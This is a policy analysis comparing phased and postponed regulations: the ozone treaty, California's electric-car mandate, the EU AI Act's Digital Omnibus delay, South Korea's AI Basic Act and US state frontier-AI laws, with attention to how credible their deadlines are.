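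### Why the later steps came

Changes to a treaty usually need every country's ratification. The Montreal Protocol avoided this for chemicals it already covered. If governments failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of members' total consumption could adjust the limits. The new limits bound all members, including those that had voted against them, and normally took effect six months after formal notice. The London cuts became binding on 7 March 1991, less than nine months after the meeting, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* gives this flexibility much of the credit. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that countries had to ratify.

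The 50% cut was also the default. It would apply in 1998 unless two-thirds of the countries voting, with at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided against it. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place by themselves.

In 1990 and at least every four years after that, governments also had to review the limits, using reports from expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. New evidence therefore reached a meeting that could act on it. According to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*, reports of faster ozone loss prompted the Copenhagen acceleration. But the trade magazine Chemical Week, in *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters*, noted that the new dates matched plans the United States and Europe had announced earlier that year. The treaty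 may have done more to bind other countries to the large producers' timetable than to persuade the producers themselves.

The treaty also discouraged countries from staying out. Members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of it taking effect, so a country could not take over the export trade by refusing to join.

Developing countries that used little got a ten-year delay, during which their annual consumption could grow to 0.3 kilograms per person. India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* (1992) reports that their consumption, excluding India and China, rose 39% between 1986 and 1990. In tonnes, though, the rise equalled only about 2% of the fall in industrialised countries.

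At first, richer countries had promised only to "facilitate" aid. The London Amendment, in UNEP's *Annex II*, created a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance. It also acknowledged that developing countries' compliance would depend on that money and on access to technology. If a country reported that it could not comply because the help was inadequate, the treaty's penalties process would be put on hold until the other governments had considered its case. Developing countries froze CFC use in 1999, halved it in 2005, cut it by 85% in 2007 and ended it in 2010, according to the Multilateral Fund's *The challenge*. By then UNEP counted 6,875 approved projects and activities. Developing countries' delay behind richer countries had grown to fourteen years, because richer countries had moved their own deadline earlier, but the later steps were completed on schedule.

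### Cheap substitutes and few producers

A rival explanation is that CFCs were easy to phase out. A handful of chemical companies made most of them and could profit from the replacements. If substitutes were also cheap and available, governments would have phased out CFCs under almost any timetable, and the treaty's design would deserve little credit.

The early figures give this some support. CFC consumption in industrialised countries fell by 34% between 1986 and 1990, before the treaty required any cut, and companies rarely make expensive reductions years before they have to. American production fell by 38% in 1990 alone, but a federal tax on CFCs began that year, so national policy explains part of the drop.

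Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes the claim that substitutes were ready. The 2021 working-paper version compares possible CFC replacements with molecules that have similar uses but no connection to the ozone problem. After the Montreal Protocol was signed, patents on the replacements rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. A London School of Economics summary with the same title concludes that almost all the research on substitutes came after the signing and lowered costs, which let governments raise their ambitions.

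This is good evidence that the research followed the treaty, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused it, because the ozone hole was also in the news and companies could expect national rules whatever happened in Montreal. Patents also don't show what the replacements cost. The most plausible account combines the two explanations: some early reductions were cheap, and the prospect of binding cuts made it worth developing substitutes for the harder uses. Having few producers helped, since each could expect a large share of the new market. In sequencing theory, support for stricter rules comes from a rival industry, but here much of it could come from the regulated companies themselves, once they had substitutes to sell.

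Part of this carries over to AI. Few companies build frontier models, and regulators can measure some of what goes into one, above all training compute. But developers have no ready substitute for more capable models that would let them keep their customers.

### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution agency, required the largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery-powered cars. These had to make up 2% of their California sales in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. The task was harder than phasing out a chemical, which a company can do on its own, because carmakers also needed willing buyers.

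Carmakers and oil companies fought the rule. In late 1995 a panel of battery experts told the board that advanced batteries would not be ready in commercial quantities by 1998. In March 1996 the board removed all requirements before 2003 and kept the 10% target. In exchange, the seven largest carmakers agreed to put a limited number of advanced-battery cars on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide. The board had a technical reason for the delay and got something in return, so this was more than a bare deferral. But it gave up the steps that would have tested whether carmakers could sell electric cars in ordinary numbers.

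The board also weakened the 2003 target. In 1998 it decided that very clean petrol cars could meet up to six of the ten percentage points, and in 2001 it let hybrids meet part of the target too. Carmakers sued, and in 2002 a federal judge blocked the rule for the next two model years. In 2003 the board rewrote the rule again so that it would restart in 2005 and companies could meet part of it with a few hundred fuel-cell cars. Later versions became stricter, and in 2022 the board voted to require that all new cars sold in 2035 be zero-emission models, a category that includes some plug-in hybrids. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution revoking the federal permission California needs for that rule, and the state sued.

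The timing supports defenders of the mandate, who say it drove technology even though the board kept postponing it. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler formed a battery research consortium with federal support in early 1991, a few months after the board acted. General Motors, Honda and Toyota had electric cars on California roads by 1997. Toyota used nickel-metal hydride batteries in both its electric RAV4 and the Prius, its first hybrid, so some of what it learned probably carried over.

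Sceptics can also point out that General Motors showed its electric prototype in January 1990, before the mandate existed, and that the prototype helped convince the board that such cars were feasible. Toyota launched the Prius in Japan, where the Californian rule did not apply, and the original rule gave no credit for hybrids. The lithium-ion batteries used in today's electric cars were first sold in 1991, in consumer electronics.

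There is therefore a good case that the mandate sped up work on electric cars in the early 1990s, a weaker case that it did so for hybrids, and very little reason to credit it with the invention of the lithium-ion battery. Its clearest commercial effect came later, through trade in credits. Carmakers that sold too few zero-emission cars could buy credits from those that sold more, and Tesla's first quarterly profit, in early 2013, depended on income from these sales. That success came under the version of the rule that survived, and nobody can say how many people would have bought the cars of 1998.

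### What the tests would have predicted

The scores below use what an observer could have known when each policy began, or soon afterwards.

| Test | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | California's mandate, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | Strong: dated cuts and expert reviews | Strong: dated sales targets |
| Default | Strong: the 50% cut applies unless a large majority stops it | Strong on paper: targets apply automatically, but the board can rewrite them |
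| Use of time | Mixed: research and reviews planned, little money promised | Strong from 1991: funded battery research |
| Present effect | Weak: no cuts before 1993 | Weak: no required sales before 1998 |
| Outside check | Mixed: countries report their own figures | Strong: the state can count cars |
| Record | Mixed: some national bans on CFCs in spray cans, but an earlier treaty without limits | Strong: a long history of strict exhaust rules |

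An observer who added up the scores would probably have trusted California more. That trust would have been misplaced, largely because California's default was easier to change. Both policies would take effect unless someone intervened, but stopping the 1998 ozone cut required agreement from countries with two-thirds of consumption, while a majority of one state board could cancel the electric-car targets. The default test should therefore also cover how many people would have to agree to change the default.

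The record test failed in 1990, when the board's history suggested that it would hold firm. It did better after 1996, when one postponement was a correct sign of more to come. California still reached the 10% share that the board wanted for 2003, roughly two decades late, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the final step would never come. By the state's count, which includes plug-in hybrids, about a quarter of the new cars sold there in 2024 were zero-emission models.

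The ozone treaty's weak present effects were a poor guide to its outcome, because companies began cutting ozone-depleting chemicals before they had to. Carmakers in California also started research years before the first required sales. The test of present effects is therefore hard to apply from a rule's text alone.

California's battery research was real, but it found that the batteries were not ready. Funded work makes a delay more useful but doesn't guarantee the next step, and an honest finding can justify another delay.

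Compliance with California's targets was easy to check by counting cars, but checking compliance could not keep the targets in force. The ozone treaty relied on national reports, yet UNEP puts compliance at over 99%, a figure based largely on those same reports. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air, and the International Science Council mentions research that found unexpected emissions of several of them.

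## The European Union's AI Act and its postponed duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have started on 2 August. California, by contrast, dropped its first electric-car targets about two years before they were due.

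The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its other dates have not changed.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission power to enforce those duties with fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
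| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For the first year they had a grace period in the strict sense, meaning that these duties applied but were not yet enforced. For high-risk systems, the duties themselves have been postponed.

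### What the duties mean for a hiring system

Suppose a supermarket chain hires staff using another company's software, which reads CVs and ranks applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. It applies even if the vendor is American, because it covers any provider that sells in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

Once the duties apply, the vendor must identify how the ranking could harm applicants, reduce those risks and test whether the measures work. It must check that its data represent the people who will apply, and search for bias, such as lower scores for women who took time off to raise children. The software must keep logs automatically. The vendor must also write instructions that include the software's accuracy, protect the software against tampering, and design it so that a recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking.

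Before selling the software, the vendor must check it against all these requirements, declare in writing that it complies, and register it in an EU database. For hiring tools, the vendor may do this check without an outside assessor. Once the software is on sale, the vendor must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The supermarket has duties too. It must follow the instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Either company can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

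An employer cannot avoid all this simply by having a person sign off on each decision. The test under the Commission's draft guidance is how much the software actually influences the outcome, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a law-firm briefing.

Applicants still have some protection before the postponed duties take effect in December 2027. Equality law already prohibits discrimination in hiring, and data-protection law limits decisions made entirely by machine. But an applicant who suspects bias has to find evidence of it, and the duties would have provided much of that evidence through logs, bias tests and notice that software was involved.

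### Why the date moved

The Act describes its requirements in general terms. It doesn't define, for instance, how representative a set of CVs must be. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Standards are voluntary, but showing compliance another way is more expensive and less certain to satisfy a regulator.

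In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission moved it to August 2025, and they missed that too, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and a senior official said it needed more time to give companies legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The Commission released the draft for consultation on 19 May, less than eleven weeks before the duties were originally due to start, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification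 Of High-Risk AI Systems* records.

Businesses also pressed for a delay. On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act, covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. American technology companies lobbied for lighter rules, and Washington also raised concerns, according to media reports cited in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

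On 4 July the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, and he listed the high-risk duties of August 2026 among the deadlines that still stood. On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing those high-risk duties.

The August deadline for standards had passed without them in the meantime, but this was hardly a surprise. CEN and CENELEC had already missed the first deadline when Regnier spoke, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had declined to rule out a delay a month earlier. It would have been more accurate to say in July that the dates stood if the standards arrived. The Commission may have feared that companies would stop preparing if it said so.

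Neither the late standards nor the lobbying alone explains the postponement. The companies also asked for a pause on the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties started on time, with a code of practice that developers could already use. This fits the Commission's claim that it postponed only what lacked support. However, the Omnibus also relaxed rules unrelated to the missing standards. For example, the original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and they now only have to take measures to support such learning. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so fewer AI systems in products count as high-risk.

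### A conditional date and a fixed one

The Commission had wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that enough support was ready, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the member states deleted the confirmation requirement.

In practice, the condition could only have brought the duties forward. It would have affected stand-alone systems only if the Commission had issued its confirmation before 2 June 2027, six months ahead of the backstop. A confirmation at the beginning of April 2027 would have started the duties in October, two months earlier than the final law does. Legislators therefore probably gave up a few months at most by deleting the condition.

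They gained a clearer deadline. Under the proposal, a vendor planning a product for 2027 would not have known until six months beforehand whether the duties applied to its launch. The proposal also gave the Commission little reason to act early. Companies would blame it for unworkable rules if it confirmed too soon, but if it did nothing, the backstop would take effect anyway and nobody in particular would be responsible.

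The effect on the standards committee matters more. CEN and CENELEC draft the AI standards in a joint committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society, whose makeup is controversial. Someone writing a report on the process met Commission officials to ask about the committee's transparency and the diversity of its experts, and later complained to the European Ombudsman. Under a conditional start, finishing a standard brings the duties closer, so a company with an expert on the committee could postpone its own obligations, up to the backstop, by raising one more objection. Delay could also happen without bad faith, because consensus drafting is slow and an expert who sees a real flaw has less reason than usual to let it go.

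With a fixed date, the same company should instead want the standard finished early, because the duties will start whether or not it exists, and proving compliance is harder without it. Groups that favour strict rules might become less flexible, however, since a late standard no longer delays the protections they want.

All of this depends on companies believing the date. The original date of August 2026 was also fixed, and it moved partly because CEN and CENELEC were late with the standards. A company could reasonably conclude that the EU has an unwritten rule of postponing the duties if the standards are late enough. The fixed dates may then create the same incentives as a conditional start without a backstop, which would be worse than what the Commission proposed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension, since the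 new dates do not depend on standards. That is sound advice for a compliance department, but the same reasoning would have applied to the August 2026 date.

### How a delay becomes an exemption

The original Act, too, exempted high-risk systems already on the market until their design changed significantly. For most systems, the cut-off for this exemption was 2 August 2026. Postponing the start date also postponed the cut-off, so vendors of stand-alone systems gained sixteen more months to launch products that may never have to comply.

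If a hiring tool goes on sale in November 2027, its vendor can keep selling it indefinitely without the bias checks, documentation or registration, while a tool that goes on sale in January 2028 must meet every requirement. The exemption covers "operators", which includes users as well as vendors, so an employer that buys the earlier tool is also exempt from the duty to tell applicants about it. For people ranked by that tool, the delay could last as long as the tool stays in use.

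Legislators closed this gap for some systems. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change, and general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027, but private high-risk systems have no final date. One argument for sparing them is that a manufacturer that sold a machine lawfully should not have to rebuild it because the law has changed. That argument is weaker for software sold by subscription, because the vendor updates it continually and can alter it for all customers at once.

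Those updates may also limit the exemption. Few vendors of AI software can leave a design alone for years, and replacing the language model underneath a hiring tool would probably count as a significant change. It is less clear which smaller changes would count. The original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which it defines partly by whether the vendor foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment, but an exempt system never had that assessment. The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, and a reading generous to vendors would make the exemption much larger than a strict one. The exemption would also give vendors a reason to avoid improvements that could end it, including those that reduce bias.

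### Unworkable duties or deferred rights?

Virkkunen defended the delay as a way to have standards and guidelines ready before the duties apply, and denied that the Commission was backing down. The European Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million. Companies mostly agreed with the delay. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports support from banks, which have a stake because software that judges a person's creditworthiness is high-risk.

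The claim that duties without standards are unworkable is more convincing for AI in certain regulated products than for hiring software. Manufacturers of those products may assess their own AI only if they apply harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover every high-risk requirement. Otherwise they have to hire an outside assessor, and governments were late in approving assessors. A vendor of hiring software may assess itself with or without standards. Without them, it would have had higher costs and more legal risk, but it could still have sold its product lawfully. Yet AI in products already had until August 2027, so the systems with the strongest case for more time did not face the imminent deadline.

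In November 2025, more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions condemned the Commission's package of digital reforms, which included the AI Act proposal and changes to data-protection law, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Their strongest argument about the AI Act is that companies receive the savings from the delay, while any harm falls on applicants, borrowers and migrants, who will not know what the missing checks would have found. The Commission did not estimate this harm. It published no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. It also expected the Act's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same because the rules themselves had not changed.

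That reasoning leaves out the fact that a right that starts sixteen months later is worth less to anyone who needed it in those months. There were also alternatives. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about the postponement and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. An employer hardly needs a technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them. Postponing only the requirements that depended on standards would have fitted the Commission's own explanation better than postponing almost everything.

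Critics won some changes. The Commission wanted to drop a registration duty for companies that use AI in a high-risk area but conclude that their own system is not high-risk. The final law keeps the duty, with a shorter form. The duty matters because it lets outsiders notice when a company has exempted itself too generously.

The Omnibus also tightened some rules. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026 and cover systems made to produce the prohibited material and systems that foreseeably produce it without adequate safeguards. The law also gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, sole supervision of many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The office is also the sole supervisor of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand explanations from staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of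 average daily turnover until a company complies.

One change lets companies start on a high-risk requirement early. Under strict conditions, vendors may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias before the high-risk duties begin. The original permission was part of the postponed chapter, so without this change this testing would have been delayed too. The law does not require the early testing.

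### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and loan decisions. Companies must manage risks, be able to explain results as far as is technically possible, provide human oversight and tell people in advance that they are using such AI. Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,000), but the science ministry announced that it would impose none for at least the first year.

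For the hiring tool, the difference in timing is substantial on paper. A Korean vendor has had legal duties since January 2026, while a European vendor has almost two more years before equivalent duties apply. The Korean vendor gets time to learn, but it has to learn by complying, and regulators see which duties cause trouble. This is close to the learning by use that Gans describes.

It may do much less in practice. The ministry also said it would investigate during the grace period only in serious cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. A company that ignores the law therefore runs little risk of discovery, and even the eventual fine is small for a large company. Fines under the EU's delayed duties could reach hundreds of millions of euros. European vendors may prepare more thoroughly for a severe rule in 2027 than Korean vendors comply with a mild one today, but there is no good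 evidence yet on either.

Korea's grace period would have addressed the European complaint about missing standards better than the one about too few assessors. It would have protected companies from punishment for honest mistakes, but some products still could not have been sold lawfully without an assessor. Hiring tools need no assessor, so the EU could have started the duties for them in August 2026 and suspended the fines, as it had just done for general-purpose models.

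### The tests, and the state of the standards

| Test | EU high-risk duties after the Omnibus | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | Strong: two exact dates | Mixed: fines wait at least a year, with no fixed end |
| Default | Fairly strong: duties start unless legislators act again | Strong for duties, weak for fines |
| Use of time | Mixed: one standard finished, several in progress | Mixed: official guidance, few investigations |
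| Present effect | Weak for hiring tools | Moderate: duties apply, but with little behind them |
| Outside check | Mixed: anyone can track the standards, but many vendors will assess themselves | Weak during the grace period |
| Record | Mixed: most dates kept, the most demanding one moved | Too short to judge, though the Act started on time |

The default is firmer than California's was, because postponing the duties again would take a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of member states. It is weaker than the ozone treaty's, since the EU assembled all those votes within eight months. Still, the approaching default put some pressure on legislators. If they had not agreed by August 2026, the duties would have started without any standards. The need to hurry gave Parliament an opening to demand the new bans in return.

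The standards bodies are using the time to do real work. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took the exceptional step of letting a standard skip its final formal vote if members approved the draft at the earlier consultation stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), members' remaining comments then wait for the next edition. This speeds up publication but risks a first edition with known faults.

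The first result was EN 18286, a standard for vendors' quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July 2026 and claimed that it "changes everything". That is too strong, because the standard covers how vendors organise their work, not matters such as how much bias in a ranking is acceptable. According to Digital Policy Alert, it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the Official Journal. The remaining harmonised standards for high-risk AI were still under development that month.

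Two of the most important standards went out as drafts for comment in May 2026: the one on risk management, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows, and the one on cybersecurity, which iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists for publication on 12 January 2027. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its consultation to its listing. At that pace, both would have legal effect in spring 2027, leaving vendors around seven months before the December deadline, and less time for any standard that is further behind.

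Other preparations will finish close to the deadline even if they stay on schedule. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring products after sale, three months before vendors of stand-alone systems need it. It estimated that its new enforcement tasks would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could reassign from existing staff. The final law provides for "adequate" resources for the AI Office but leaves the funding to the ordinary budget process.

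Countries have made uneven progress. Germany has put its Federal Network Agency in charge, with its financial regulator responsible for AI in financial services. But in October 2026 Andres Ojaver, an Estonian legal consultant, said that member states were still setting up supervisory authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). He is one observer and did not predict another delay, though legislators gave unready authorities and missing standards as the two reasons for the first one.

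The first postponement took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a second postponement by 27 March 2027 for it to take effect before the duties for stand-alone systems apply. The standards on risk management and cybersecurity should be ready at roughly that time if they progress at the same pace as the first standard.

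## American state laws in California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have placed a growing set of duties on frontier developers. Colorado, by contrast, passed a law on high-risk systems that resembled the EU's, postponed it, and then repealed it before it took effect.

### A veto and a lighter law

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 1 January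 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of its training compute, or 30% for repeat offences.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous and applied strict standards to large ones even for basic tasks. But he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he commissioned the expert group that wrote the California Report of June 2025.

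Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. All developers above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

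Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

California's SB 53 makes voluntary safety policies enforceable. A company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, but it breaks the law if it then ignores them. It can still rewrite its policy, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

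SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require audits. An earlier draft would have required audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of the bill, explains that legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a provision that let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department must send the legislature recommended updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

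SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and nobody had yet been hurt, SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the theft counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, which leaves out some of the early evidence that incident reports are meant to provide.

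SB 53 does little about Newsom's objection that smaller models can be dangerous, because it uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, and exempts companies with lower revenue from most duties. It better meets his demand that rules rest on evidence, since the expert report came first and the law is mainly meant to collect more evidence.

### New York, Illinois and California again

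New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version replaced much of the original text with text from California's law and adopted that law's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes.

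New York's main addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the office can write rules, so some details can change without a new legislative vote. When Hochul signed the bill, she announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

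Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the California and New York laws. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in either state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification.

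In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up a system for independent verification organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Participation under SB 813 is voluntary, according to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney. California is therefore starting to build an auditing profession, but Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers by law to hire an auditor.

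| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk, audits | Audits from 1 January 2026 | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | 1 January 2026 | $1 million |
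| RAISE Act, New York | As in California | Similar, with a dedicated state office | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | As in California | Similar, plus annual independent audits | 1 January 2027; audits 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 813, California | Developers that volunteer | Outside assessment | 1 January 2027 | None for staying out |

### Did the lighter law lead to the stricter ones?

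Supporters of sequencing would expect SB 53 to have made stricter laws easier to pass. The dates are consistent with this in Illinois but not in New York, where the legislature passed its bill about three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Hochul and legislative leaders did use SB 53 as the framework for New York's final text, JD Supra reports, but that text replaced a stricter bill. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the result narrower and less punitive than the June version. SB 53 probably made New York's law weaker but easier for Hochul to sign.

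The evidence that SB 53 helped a later law pass is better for Illinois. SB 315, which passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5, closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). There is also a practical link, since auditors need something to check a company against, and the published framework provides it. Still, the idea of audits is older than SB 53, and borrowed wording does not prove that Illinois needed California's example to pass a law. SB 53 probably helped, but SB 1047 might have served as a template just as well had Newsom signed it.

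McNerney credits the governor's expert panel for SB 813, and the panel also shaped SB 53. If he is right, the two laws share a cause, and the earlier one may not have led to the later one.

The industry was divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported it, two trade groups opposed it, and three more wanted further amendments, although some may not have had time to respond to the final concessions. Trade associations also opposed SB 813, even though it is voluntary. A ready-made text does not guarantee passage either. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

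### Colorado's two postponements and repeal

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law also required risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before its February 2026 effective date.

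In a 2025 special session, Colorado lawmakers agreed only to postpone the state's AI law to 30 June 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), a working group that included lawmakers and staff of the governor and attorney general then tried to break the deadlock. Meanwhile xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to ComplianceHub (2026).

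On 14 May 2026, 47 days before Colorado's AI Act was due to start, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and neither version applies until then. It drops the earlier law's main duties but still requires companies to disclose their use of AI in these decisions and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

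Under the new law, an applicant in Denver should learn that the hiring software discussed earlier was involved in the decision. But the law will not have required the vendor or the employer to assess the software for bias beforehand.

Legislators mostly used the extra time to negotiate whether to keep the duties, rather than to make them easier to meet. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that they removed many important safety and testing requirements and delayed the law again. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that many technology companies had warned that the 2024 law would drive businesses out of Colorado. ComplianceHub gives the final votes as 34 to 1 and 57 to 6, so the compromise had support well beyond the law's original opponents. Some of those votes may reflect pressure from Washington and the governor,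 which Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) says contributed to the change.

The negotiations also produced one improvement. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law requires the attorney general to write detailed rules, which the 2024 law only allowed. This partly addresses the complaint that the duties were vague. But LawFuel warns that enforcement depends on these rules and that a court stay was holding up the attorney general's work. The duties could therefore take effect in January before anyone can enforce them.

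### The case against going state by state

Companies that operate nationally would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, points to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect to do it. States may also define AI products differently. He argues that the burden falls most heavily on small businesses, which may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

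The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that a single federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

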